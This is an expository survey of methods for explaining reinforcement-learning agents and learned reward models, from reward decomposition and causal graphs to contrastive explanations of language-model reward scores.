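Suppose that on an ordinary morning the long corridor is 8 points better than the short one for delivery, 5 points worse for energy and 4 points worse for safety because it passes a staircase. The total difference is −1, so the robot takes the short corridor. Today a crowd has made the short corridor more dangerous, and the long one is now 1 point better for safety. The total difference is +4, so the robot takes the long corridor:

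| Type | Ordinary morning | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +8 | +8 |
| Energy | −5 | −5 |
| Safety | −4 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | +4 |

Only safety has changed. The delivery advantage of 8 alone outweighs today's disadvantage of 5, so MSX⁺ contains only delivery. But someone who uses these corridors every day would want to hear about safety, because the delivery advantage was there yesterday too. The robot could find the abnormal reason by comparing today's reward differences with its usual ones, but MSX does not include this step.

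MSX also selects reasons without regard to which ones matter to the person asking. A technician investigating why the battery keeps running down needs to know about any difference in energy, however small. An RDX would show that difference, but an MSX might leave it out.

### Who chooses and names the types

The choice of reward types affects which reasons an MSX includes. van Seijen and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to split a reward function. Suppose the robot's designer had combined delivery and energy into one type called "service". The long corridor's advantage of 5 over the short corridor for delivery and its disadvantage of 6 for energy would become a disadvantage of 1 for service. The total disadvantage, including time, would fall to 4, and safety alone would outweigh it. MSX⁺ would change from safety and delivery to safety alone, although the robot and its decision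 would be the same.

The choice of reward types also determines what problems people can find. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to play Lunar Lander, a game in which a rocket must land safely. Besides rewards for landing and penalties for crashing, the game gives shaping rewards, extra points that guide the agent while it learns. The researchers split the shaping rewards into separate types, such as speed and distance from the landing pad. They found that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. They might have missed this if they had combined the speed and crash penalties into one "safety" type.

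The separate values also revealed a fault in training. An agent trained with HRA predicted large positive values for some types of reward that could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the algorithm that adjusted the neural network. It had produced small positive values early on, and later updates magnified them. The total would probably not have revealed this, because a total can be positive or negative.

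In most of this research, the designer chooses the types of reward. Erwig and colleagues have the programmer label each reward in the code, and argue that natural divisions are often obvious to whoever decides when the agent earns points. This is convenient, but the person asking for an explanation may divide the rewards differently. Hospital staff might want to distinguish collisions with patients from collisions with furniture, while the robot's designer counts both under safety.

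In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) defend choosing the categories by hand. They argue that without meaningful categories, explanations have to rely on methods such as saliency maps, which people must interpret for themselves. In their method, the designer chooses features of the future that people can understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing. These features don't have to be types of reward. The agent predicts each one, and a neural network combines the predictions into a Q-value.

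Because the network does not simply add the predictions up, subtracting one action's predictions from the other's no longer shows how much each prediction matters. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients to calculate each prediction's contribution, with the rejected action as the baseline. The contributions add up to the difference between the two Q-values, and the same procedure as before can select an MSX. The baseline comes directly from the question, unlike in most SHAP software.

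Lin and colleagues used this method to find a mistake in an agent that balanced a pole on a moving cart. Near the left end of the track, the agent pushed the cart further left, which risked ending the game. The explanation showed that the agent gave too much weight to keeping the pole upright and too little to avoiding the end of the track. The agent did not make the same mistake at the right end, so they concluded that it needed more training on the left.

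Software can also choose the types. In Kim and colleagues' system, a language model reads the code of the reward function, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return them separately. This saves work, but someone still has to check that the parts make sense and add up to the original reward. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with cases where nobody knows the separate rewards in advance. It trains a neural network to find the parts of the state that are just enough to predict each one. A person would then have to name them.

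Names can mislead even when the numbers are correct. The robot's "safety" reward covers only collisions, so the robot would lose no safety points for blocking a fire exit. Someone who reads that the long corridor was "safer" could easily assume that the robot had considered fire exits. "Fewer collisions" would be a more accurate name, but it still wouldn't tell the person waiting for the parcel whether the robot was avoiding a crowd, a ladder or a wet floor. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers rewards alone an incomplete explanation because they are not connected to anything in the agent's surroundings.

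## What reward types leave out: causes in the world and the person asking

The delivery robot's Q-values rate the long corridor 8 points better for safety than the short one. To find out whether this difference affected the robot's choice, an engineer can set every safety value to zero at the moment of decision and let the robot choose again. She can then do the same for each of the other types:

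| Type removed | Long corridor | Short corridor | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 3 | Long corridor |
| Safety | 9 | 12 | 4 | Short corridor |
| Delivery | −12 | −12 | −8 | Wait |
| Smoothness | 5 | 1 | −1 | Long corridor |
| Energy | 16 | 5 | 7 | Long corridor |
| Time | 14 | 6 | 10 | Long corridor |

The robot takes the short corridor if safety is removed from its reward, and waits if delivery is removed. Both types are therefore causes of its choice, and they are also the two reasons in MSX⁺ for preferring the long corridor to the short one. Removing smoothness makes no difference. Energy and time both count against the long corridor, so removing either one leaves it ahead. They still matter, since the robot would have chosen differently if the energy penalty for the long corridor had been 6 points larger.

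Reward decomposition passes this version of the causal test almost by design, because the robot chooses by adding up the same numbers that appear in the explanation. This is an advantage over LIME and SHAP, which estimate from the outside what influenced a decision. But the advantage holds only for agents that choose this way. In an actor–critic method, a separate part of the agent picks the action, so erasing a value after training might not affect the agent's choice.

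Erasing the safety values is also different from training a robot without a safety reward. The remaining values are still those of a robot that will avoid collisions from the next step onwards. A robot that had never lost points for collisions would have learned different values for delivery and time, and might choose differently from the robot in the table.

The expected loss of safety points is a cause inside the robot. The person waiting for the parcel probably wants to know about a cause in the world, such as the crowd, and what would have happened in the short corridor. An engineer who thinks the robot is too cautious wants to know which training experiences made it that way. The Q-values contain none of this. If the camera had mistaken reflections for a crowd, the robot would have given the same explanation. Reward decomposition therefore passes the causal test for quantities inside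 the agent, but its explanations contain no claims about the world or training that could be tested.

### What the agent saw

A saliency map for each type of reward could help connect rewards to the world, but such maps can mislead. *Breakout* is a video game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. Saliency maps of one agent highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting disappeared.

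*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which cites this experiment, gives another example from the game *Gopher*. A farmer protects carrots, earning 0.8 points for hitting a gopher and 0.15 points for filling in a hole. The saliency map for the hole-filling Q-value highlighted the scoreboard. Filling a hole raises the score, so the map showed an effect of the action as if it were a cause.

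The paper's own method finds the parts of the picture behind each type of reward by learning a mask for each type that hides everything else. The masks are trained to leave little of the picture visible and to overlap as little as possible. The researchers also alter parts of the picture they know to be irrelevant and train the agent's internal representation not to change in response, which is meant to keep out things like the scoreboard.

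In *Gopher*, the resulting masks followed the farmer and the gopher. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, one mask picked out the ghosts, another the energy pills and a third the dots. The agent chose the same action from the visible parts as from the whole picture 85% of the time in *Gopher* but only 66% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The rewards in *Ms. Pac-Man* depend on one another, because the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. When the researchers dropped the pressure to keep the masks small and separate, the match in *Ms. Pac-Man* rose to 88%. But by their rough measure, these masks left 93% of the picture visible, up from 44%.

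In another version, the agent learns its Q-values from the masked pictures alone. This should make the explanation more faithful, since the agent cannot use anything the mask hides. But it scored about 20 points in *Ms. Pac-Man*, compared with 28 for the agent that saw everything, and its masks in *Gopher* were less precise. This version did better on a small grid game where the researchers knew the right answer.

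When an agent's state consists of named features instead of pictures, Shapley values can divide the credit for a choice among those features. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) imagine a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right.

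Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining the car's behaviour, the outcome, and a prediction. The arrow on the sign explains why the car turned right, but not how far it travels, because the route to the left is equally long. The distance on the sign helps an observer predict the length of the journey, even if the car ignores it. They argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused the three.

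To calculate the values, someone has to decide what the car would do if it could not see part of the sign. Suppose car A follows the arrow if it can see one and otherwise picks a direction at random. Car B turns right if it sees either the arrow or "10 miles", and otherwise picks at random:

| | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In both cases the credit adds up to 0.5, because seeing the whole sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. The two cars make the same turn at this junction but get different explanations, which is correct if they use the sign differently.

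Usually nobody knows how an agent would act with part of its input missing. Beechey and colleagues suggest averaging its actions over all the situations it normally encounters that match the visible features. As with lifting ability in the removal company's data, this can credit a feature that the agent ignores. If only one sign in the city reads "10 miles", the distance gets half the credit even for car A, although repainting the distance would not change which way that car turns. Treating the features as independent avoids this mistake but includes combinations that could never occur.

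### What the agent expects to happen

Knowing that the robot saw a crowd doesn't tell us what it expected to happen as a result. Lin and colleagues' embedded self-predictions help because the agent bases its Q-values on predictions of things like fuel use. An engineer can change one of these predictions and see whether the agent chooses a different action, so they are as easy to test as types of reward. Saulières describes two related ideas. Tsuchiya and colleagues split the Q-value by the type of state the agent might reach, using types that the user names in advance. Cruz and colleagues have the agent track how likely it is to reach its goal and how many steps this will take.

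None of these predictions explains how one event leads to the next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds these links with a causal graph. Its main example is an agent playing *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. In the graph, workers affect the number of supply depots, depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers, and soldiers affect how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. Each arrow is labelled with the action through which one variable affects the other. A person draws the arrows, and a program then estimates the size of each effect by fitting equations to the agent's training experience.

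Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The agent has one depot, and the program finds by simulation that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had three. The number of depots is the difference between the two cases, so the program answers that the agent built a depot to have more of them, in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This answer follows Lipton's Difference Condition and, unlike an RDX, connects the reward to something in the game.

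For longer chains, the program keeps only the first and last links, whatever the question. This shortens the answer, but someone who already knows the agent's goal may be asking about the middle links.

More seriously, the agent doesn't use the graph to choose its actions. The graph describes how the game works, while the agent learned by trial and error which actions lead to reward. It might build depots out of a habit unrelated to soldiers, and the explanation would be the same. One could check this by giving the agent two extra depots and seeing whether it now builds barracks. Madumal and colleagues used their equations to predict the agent's next action in six environments, and judged them accurate enough to be useful. This is some evidence that the graph matches the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent acts for the reasons in the graph.

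The foil may also be a whole plan, such as waiting for the crowd to clear and then taking the short corridor. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn such a plan into a second policy. Their agent crosses a grid that contains a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program adds a bonus to the Q-value of each move in the user's plan:

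Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

The bonus is meant to be just large enough to make the agent prefer the user's move. It also fades with distance from the place where the user asked the question, according to the weight:

w = e^(−(d/σ)²)

Here d is the distance and σ sets how far the plan extends. At a distance of 3σ the weight is about 0.0001, so the agent has returned to its usual policy. The program simulates both policies, translates the results into concepts such as "in a trap" or "next to the monster", and reports the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other. For the delivery robot, the answer might be that waiting would have made the parcel late.

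But the simulation can miss unlikely events. In a partly random environment, the simplest version follows the most probable next state at every step. If the short corridor had a one-in-ten chance of a collision, the simulated robot would get through safely every time, and the explanation would leave out the risk that caused the detour. van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could instead track the possible paths, which would be safer here.

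Another option is to show people the consequences of the action the agent rejected. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present COViz, a program they tested on an agent driving a green car on a simulated motorway. At each step, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it drive as usual for several more steps, then returns to the original moment and continues with the action the agent preferred. The user sees a red rectangle leave the green car and follow the rejected path. For an overview of the agent, COViz selects the moments when the two paths lead to states whose values differ most.

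A video of the robot bumping into people in the short corridor would show the customer the crowd, but she would have to guess whether the robot was avoiding harm to people or delay to her parcel. Reward types supply that reason, so Amitai and colleagues also display the two kinds of explanation together. Six of the eight papers on reward decomposition that Saulières lists also combine it with another method.

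COViz normally takes its foil from the agent, not from the user. For the robot, the short corridor and waiting tie for second place, so COViz would have to pick one arbitrarily. Amitai and colleagues note that COViz could let the user choose the foil.

### Why the agent learned to act this way

Some questions are about habits rather than single decisions. *BXRL* gives the example of a music service that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Playing the song isn't wrong on any single occasion, so explaining one choice would miss the problem. The paper therefore defines a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly the policy shows the behaviour.

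Such a measure can include a foil. To ask why the robot takes the long corridor on crowded mornings but not on quiet ones, one would use:

m = P(long corridor | crowded morning) − P(long corridor | quiet morning)

If a robot that chooses partly at random takes the long corridor 90% of the time on crowded mornings and 20% of the time on quiet ones, m is 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). The question is then why m is so high, and an RDX cannot represent that question.

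*BXRL* proposes adapting existing methods to answer such questions, but does not implement the adaptations. One method, from Hu and colleagues, scores each experience an agent learned from. It compares the direction in which the experience pushed the agent's neural network with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour. An engineer could use the scores to find out, for example, that a few bad collisions made the robot avoid crowds. Another method would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings the behaviour down to a chosen level.

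The scores cover only one round of training at a time. An early collision may have kept the robot out of short corridors for weeks and so determined what it had a chance to learn later, but the scores would not show this. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. An engineer can therefore use high scores to choose which experiences to examine, but she would still have to retrain the robot without those experiences to pass the causal test.

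It can also be hard to measure the right behaviour. Two drivers may both overtake, one pulling out 20 metres behind the next car and the other 10 metres behind it. A measure based on what happens at 20 metres would miss the second driver's overtaking. *BXRL* suggests ways to address this but does not test them.

Sometimes the cause of a behavior is the reward function, not any particular experience. In *BXRL*'s driving simulation, the agent loses 1 point for a collision and gains up to 0.4 points per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right. It first learned to avoid collisions by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. After about 4 million steps of training, it began to speed up and crash more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties for crashing.

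### What each method requires

All these methods need something that reward decomposition does not:

| Method | What it adds | What someone has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Causal state distillation | The parts of a scene behind each type of reward | Several types of reward, and knowledge of what is irrelevant in the scene |
| Shapley values | Each feature's share in a choice | Named features, and an assumption about how the agent acts without some of them |
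| Embedded self-predictions | The events the agent predicts | A list of events worth predicting |
| Causal graph | The steps from an action to a goal | The graph, or enough data to learn one |
| Expected consequences | The results of the user's plan | A model of the environment, and concepts to describe it |
| COViz | A view of the rejected path | A simulator that can return to an earlier moment |
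| Scores for training experiences | The experiences behind a habit | A measure of the habit, and records of training |

These requirements are much easier to meet in a video game than in a hospital. Nobody can return a real robot and crowd to the moment before the robot turned, so COViz would have to simulate the crowd, and its video would be only as accurate as the simulation. Some requirements are becoming easier to meet. For example, Saulières describes work by Yu and colleagues in which a program learns the causal graph from the agent's experience, although a learned graph may contain wrong arrows.

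Most of the methods also depend on a list of concepts that the designer chose in advance. If the list includes "crowd" but not "wet floor", the robot's explanation will never mention a wet floor, even when that is why the robot turned. The explanation might instead cite the nearest concept on the list, and the user would have no way of telling.

### Answering the person who asks

A chart of reward differences is not adapted to the person asking, and it leaves follow-up questions unanswered. The customer and the guard see the same bars, although the guard can already see the crowd. If he asks why the robot expected collisions, the chart does not contain the answer.

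If the robot could trace its low safety values to the crowd, it could easily fit its answer to the guard. He already knows about the crowd, so it could leave out safety and tell him that the short corridor was also worse for the delivery. But the Q-values don't record what made them low. A system needs some knowledge of causes in the world to work out which of its reasons a person already knows.

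A program also needs information about what the person asking already knows. The causal graph for *StarCraft II* contains many facts that a player may or may not know. Madumal and colleagues adopt Halpern and Pearl's view that an explanation consists of causes the explainee doesn't already know, but they assume that the program has no information about what the explainee knows. An expert and a beginner who ask the same question therefore get the same answer.

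Interactive tools do better at responding to the person asking. An early example by Hayes and Shah lets people ask when an agent will take a certain action, and answers by listing the conditions that tend to go with that action. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that this describes what the agent does without giving its reasons.

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) criticise most explanations of learning agents for answering researchers' questions instead of users'. Their system lets users search a library of video clips by choosing from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. It translates these choices into a logical formula and looks for clips that match. In the motorway simulation, someone could ask for clips in which the car moves from lane 1 to lane 4. After watching a few, they could narrow the search to clips in which the car stays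 behind another car the whole time.

In *Frogger*, a game where a frog has to cross a road and a river, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason. To test a guess about the cause, a user could search for clips where the agent does this while the road ahead is clear. The menus for this game allow almost 11 billion different searches, but a domain expert has to choose the menu options in advance. The system also only returns clips and leaves the user to explain them. It can show the robot taking the long corridor on many crowded mornings, but not what the robot would have done if the crowd had left.

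A language model can replace the menus. TalkToAgent, from Kim and colleagues, already lets people describe a foil in their own words. *Causal State Distillation* suggests that language models could also describe what each of its masks shows. A front end like this could pass the social test, as a language model could in the loan example.

The language model may answer from its general knowledge of robots instead of from this robot's values. "I wanted to keep everyone safe" is a plausible reason for almost any detour. As in lending, it is therefore safer to have the language model put into words reasons taken from another source, here the Q-values or a simulation. A tester can check whether the explanation depends on the robot's values by changing the safety values so that the robot chooses differently, and seeing whether the explanation changes too.

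Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, argue that such a conversation would have to move between several levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the robot would report that it perceived people standing in the short corridor. At the next, it would give its aim of avoiding collisions. Above that, it would say how it expected other people to act, such as by staying where they were. At the highest level, it would explain how other people's expectations affected it, for example that visitors expect a robot to give way. Reward types mainly help explain the robot's aims. According to Dazeley and colleagues, most research on explaining AI stays at the lowest level.

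They think reinforcement learning is a good basis for all the levels because an agent's actions lead from one state to the next, so a record of its experience contains information about cause and effect that a classifier's separate decisions lack. The argument is reasonable but needs some care, because a crowd may disperse after the robot turns away even though the robot didn't cause it.

In an early survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) found that researchers often neglected the people who would receive the explanations and ignored insights from psychology and philosophy. Researchers had evaluated five of the 13 methods selected for the survey for how useful or satisfying they were to users, and only three of those five gave contrastive explanations.

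Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 counts 55 with a user study out of 238, or 23%. The share in Puiutta and Veith was larger, at five out of 13, but they had picked a few methods to discuss, so the figures do not show that the share has fallen. The number of user studies has clearly grown. Only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another method. Saulières also urges researchers to build a usable interface for each method. For reward decomposition, that would mean at least letting people name their own foil and ask what accounts for each bar.

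## Explaining the reward function itself

Hospital staff may want the delivery robot to keep clear of people but be unable to say how many points it should lose for a near miss. The robot's designer could instead show them pairs of video clips, ask which behaviour is better, and train a neural network to give higher rewards to the behaviour they choose. If the robot was also moving slowly in every clip where it kept clear of people, the network may learn to reward slowness, and the robot will then move slowly even in empty corridors.

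A reward model is a network that learns rewards from human choices or demonstrations. Engineers use reward models for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as driving considerately or giving helpful answers. But nobody can tell what the network rewards by reading it, so a mistake may go unnoticed until an agent has learned to act on it.

Someone watching the robot might ask why it is crawling. "Because it expected more reward for moving slowly" is true but doesn't explain the mistake, which is in the reward model. To find the mistake, someone has to ask why crawling scores higher than moving at walking pace. Questions about the agent and its rewards need separate answers because bad behavior can come from poor learning or from a bad reward function. Reward decomposition is little help here because it needs named types of reward, and a reward model usually produces a single number.

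### Comparing two paths

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a reward model by showing how it scores two ways of acting. A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through and the actions it takes. A counterfactual trajectory explanation consists of two short stretches of behaviour, with the average reward for each:

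{(original stretch, its average reward), (alternative stretch, its average reward)}

Both stretches of behaviour start in the same state, but the agent then acts differently in each. For example, a car might receive a reward of 4 for driving straight ahead and 2 for swerving. A user could guess from this that the reward model penalises swerving, or getting close to the next lane.

Wehner and colleagues believe this is the first principled use of counterfactual explanations for reward functions. Sanneman and Shah had studied how well people understand simpler explanations, but only for reward functions that add up weighted features. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps to a learned reward function and checked the maps with inputs they altered by hand, whereas Wehner and colleagues' method generates counterfactuals automatically.

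The method alters whole stretches of states because changing a single state could produce a situation that no sequence of actions leads to, and would hide any reward for a plan that takes several steps. Averaging the reward prevents a stretch from scoring higher just because it is longer, but the average leaves out whatever happens afterwards. The delivery robot might earn more reward over its first three steps into the short corridor and then lose it in the crowd. The explanation therefore shows what the reward model favours, which may differ from what the agent should do.

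An agent could depart from its path in countless ways, so the method needs a standard for choosing one. Wehner and colleagues found nine criteria in earlier research on counterfactual explanations. Their method meets three of them automatically and searches for alternatives that do well on the other six:

| Criterion | What the search favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward |
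| Proximity | Two stretches that are otherwise similar |
| Diversity | Examples unlike those the user has already seen |
| State importance | A starting point where the agent strongly favours some actions over others |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward, which a trained agent might plausibly choose |
| Sparsity | Short stretches |

The program rescales each criterion from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results to get a quality score. The criteria often conflict. For example, two very similar stretches seldom receive very different rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest trying several sets of weights and keeping the set that teaches a particular user the most.

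To find a good alternative, the program adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. From a state on the original path, it tries an action, completes the stretch with random actions and scores the resulting explanation. After ten trials, it chooses the action that led to the best explanations and repeats the process from the next state. One available action is to end the stretch. The program ignores actions that the trained agent would almost never take. It runs this search from every state on the original path and keeps the best explanation it finds.

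A faster method makes the agent leave its path three times and then lets it act as usual. Wehner and colleagues compared both methods with random alternatives.

### A neural network in place of a person

The test took place in a simulated burning building. The player earns 10 points for each person it rescues, out of seven, and 1 point for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues trained an expert agent on these rewards, recorded 1,000 of its runs and trained a reward model on the recordings. Each method then produced 1,000 explanations of that reward model:

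| Method | Average quality | Seconds per explanation | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.76 |
| Depart and continue | 1.32 | 5.46 | 4.96 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.41 |

The weights in this comparison varied at random between 0 and 1, so a perfect explanation would score 3 on average, but conflicts between the criteria make that score unattainable.

These scores measure only how well each method met its own criteria. To test whether a person could learn anything from the explanations, the researchers trained a neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in. The network received 46 facts about each stretch, such as how many people the player rescued and how far the player was from the extinguisher. It learned to predict the average reward for each of the two stretches and the difference between them. The researchers then compared its predictions with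 the reward model's outputs for new explanations.

Networks that learned from the tree search's explanations predicted rewards best, and those that learned from random ones did much worse. But the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the best predictions accounted for only about 36% of the variation in rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples, or that the 46 facts left out something important. The reward model was also noisy, often giving different rewards to situations that looked alike.

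The network had to predict rewards, whereas a person checking a reward model has to notice where it departs from what the designers wanted. Wehner and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people notice this.

### Whether shorter explanations help

The researchers also generated explanations with 30 random sets of weights and measured how much the network learned from the explanations each set produced. It learned most when validity had a high weight. The weight on sparsity made almost no difference, though a higher weight was sometimes associated with slightly worse learning.

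This is only weak evidence against the finding that people want to hear only a few causes. A neural network can consider dozens of features at once, while a person can reason about only a few. Sparsity also could make little difference in this experiment, because the tree search's stretches already averaged under three steps. Moreover, sparsity here meant short stretches, and two short stretches can still differ in many ways. The most informative set of weights did give sparsity a high weight, 0.851, but this may be a coincidence, since there were only 30 sets to choose from.

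### Scores for a language model's answers

Companies often train chatbots to give answers that a reward model scores highly. This kind of reward model is usually a language model that engineers have modified to produce a single number. It learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, using a formula that turns two scores into a probability:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

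If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the probability that A is preferred to B is 88%. It would be the same if they scored 103 and 101, because only the difference counts. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score has no clear meaning outside such a comparison. "Why did this answer score 3?" is therefore a poor question until someone names another answer to compare it with.

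Jiang and colleagues edit the two answers and check whether the ranking changes. They use 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, politeness and length. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words and rewrites the text around them, making the higher-scoring answer worse or the lower-scoring one better. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. The higher-scoring answer loses points but stays ahead when it is made vague, and falls behind when it is made to encourage cheating. They conclude that harmlessness matters more to this ranking than helpfulness.

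The tests covered three small reward models and three sets of human choices. At least one edit to each answer reversed the ranking in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness and 80% of those about helpfulness. The figure was 33% for the third set, which had much longer answers, where a small edit probably has less effect. Two simpler ways of generating edits reached 26% at most.

The edits can show that two reward models agree for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their training data. Both gave a higher score to an answer that withheld private information about a phone number's owner. One reversed its ranking after edits to the answer's tone, relevance and assertiveness, among other things. The other, which was trained on examples about harmlessness, did so only after edits that affected sensitive information or how informative the answer was.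 The original scores alone would not have revealed this difference, though it comes from a single example, which the researchers picked as typical of both models.

Some edits also exposed a clear fault in the reward models by adding "the hell" to polite replies such as "What do you mean?" Across 110 such cases, the worst of five models scored the rude version higher 75% of the time, and the best did so 15% of the time.

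### Training a model to write the explanations

A fixed list of attributes can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to describe in its own words what a reward model favours. GPT-4o first explained 4,825 pairs of answers, and a smaller model learned to imitate it. The smaller model then wrote several possible explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. Another language model tested each explanation with two edits, adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. Further training made the smaller model more likely to write explanations like those that passed.

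The final test used 300 new pairs of answers, with three explanations for each. On the reward model FsfairX, 48.44% of RewardExplainer's explanations passed, compared with 35.57% of GPT-4o's and 21.05% for the method from Jiang and colleagues. An explanation passed if both edits moved the score in the right direction by any amount, even if the ranking of the two answers stayed the same. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass. RewardExplainer did better than that, but more than half of its explanations failed. The same explainer had a smaller lead over GPT-4o on two other reward models, with 41.43% against 35.00% on one and 42.86% against 38.11% on the other.

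One explanation that passed showed that the reward model gave higher scores for step-by-step working even when the working was wrong. It compared two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, both incorrect, since v is −1. The answer that worked through several steps to reach 24 scored 4.8, while the one that just gave 4 scored 2.4. RewardExplainer attributed the difference to the steps. Removing them from the long answer lowered its score by 3.6, and adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, still below the long answer's original score.

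He and colleagues also had an AI judge rate each set of explanations from 0 to 2 on contrast (describing a real difference between the answers), scope (being neither too broad nor too narrow) and direction (attributing the behaviour to the right answer). On FsfairX, RewardExplainer averaged 1.65, GPT-4o 1.29 and the method from Jiang and colleagues 0.75. These ratings measure how well an explanation describes the two answers, not whether the difference it describes affected the reward score.

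The researchers then used RewardExplainer to look for rewards for style over substance. They found six in one reward model, including rewards for padding, formal wording and repeating the user's details. They retrained the model on examples in which the worse answer had these features, and its accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so the explanations account for only about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

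### Tracing a bad answer to human choices

An engineer who finds that a reward function favors padding may want to know which training examples caused this. These examples record people's choices between answers, which can be misleading. In one comparison from a public dataset, a user asks where to learn about selling on Amazon. One answer names specific resources, and the other recommends a page without saying which one. The annotator preferred the second answer.

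Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, try to find the comparisons responsible for a particular bad answer. Inside the reward model, a long list of numbers called features represents each answer, and the score is a weighted sum of these features. Liu and colleagues subtract the features of the rejected answer in each training comparison from those of the preferred one. They then look for comparisons whose weighted average matches the features of the bad answer:

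features of bad answer = Σ wᵢ (features of preferred answerᵢ − features of rejected answerᵢ)

The weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The bad answer's score is then the same weighted average of the score differences in those comparisons. If two comparisons have weights of 0.5 each, and their preferred answers beat the rejected ones by 6 and 4 points, the bad answer scores 5. Many sets of comparisons might produce a match, so the program starts with the comparison closest to the bad answer and adds the next closest until a match is possible. If the bad answer has no exact match, the program uses the nearest set of features that does.

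Such a match does not prove that those comparisons caused the high score. The reward model might have learned the same features from thousands of other comparisons. The method also explains a single score, which has no clear meaning without a second answer to compare it with.

To test their explanations, Liu and colleagues partly reversed the reward model's training on the comparisons they had found. They then retrained the language model on the prompts that had produced bad answers. The new answers beat the old ones between 68.6% and 81.3% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the judge. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improves answers, but weaker evidence that they found the right comparisons, because extra training on those prompts might have helped anyway. A stricter test would be to reverse the training on an equal number of other comparisons and see whether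 the answers improved less.

### Telling people what a robot has not learned

An explanation can also help people correct a reward function while the robot is still learning it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu study a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup of coffee from people who guide it by hand. If the arm's distance from a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, people may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The demonstrations alone don't show which is true.

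The program compares the variation in each feature with the variation expected if people were paying attention to that feature or ignoring it. It identifies the features people seem to have neglected and produces a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". People then give more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told everyone the four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both the laptop and people. Each person gave corrective demonstrations under three conditions. The researchers measured how much the corrections improved the learned reward function, by checking how well the movements it favoured met the four goals:

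| What people received first | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A demonstration of the robot's own attempt | −0.016 |
| A message naming the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The message led to a significantly better result, but the learning method also differed. After the message, the program learned mainly about the named feature from the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. The other two conditions gave no basis for this adjustment. Without the adjustment, the average change after the message was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied it to all three conditions, the message still had the best result, but the differences were no longer significant.

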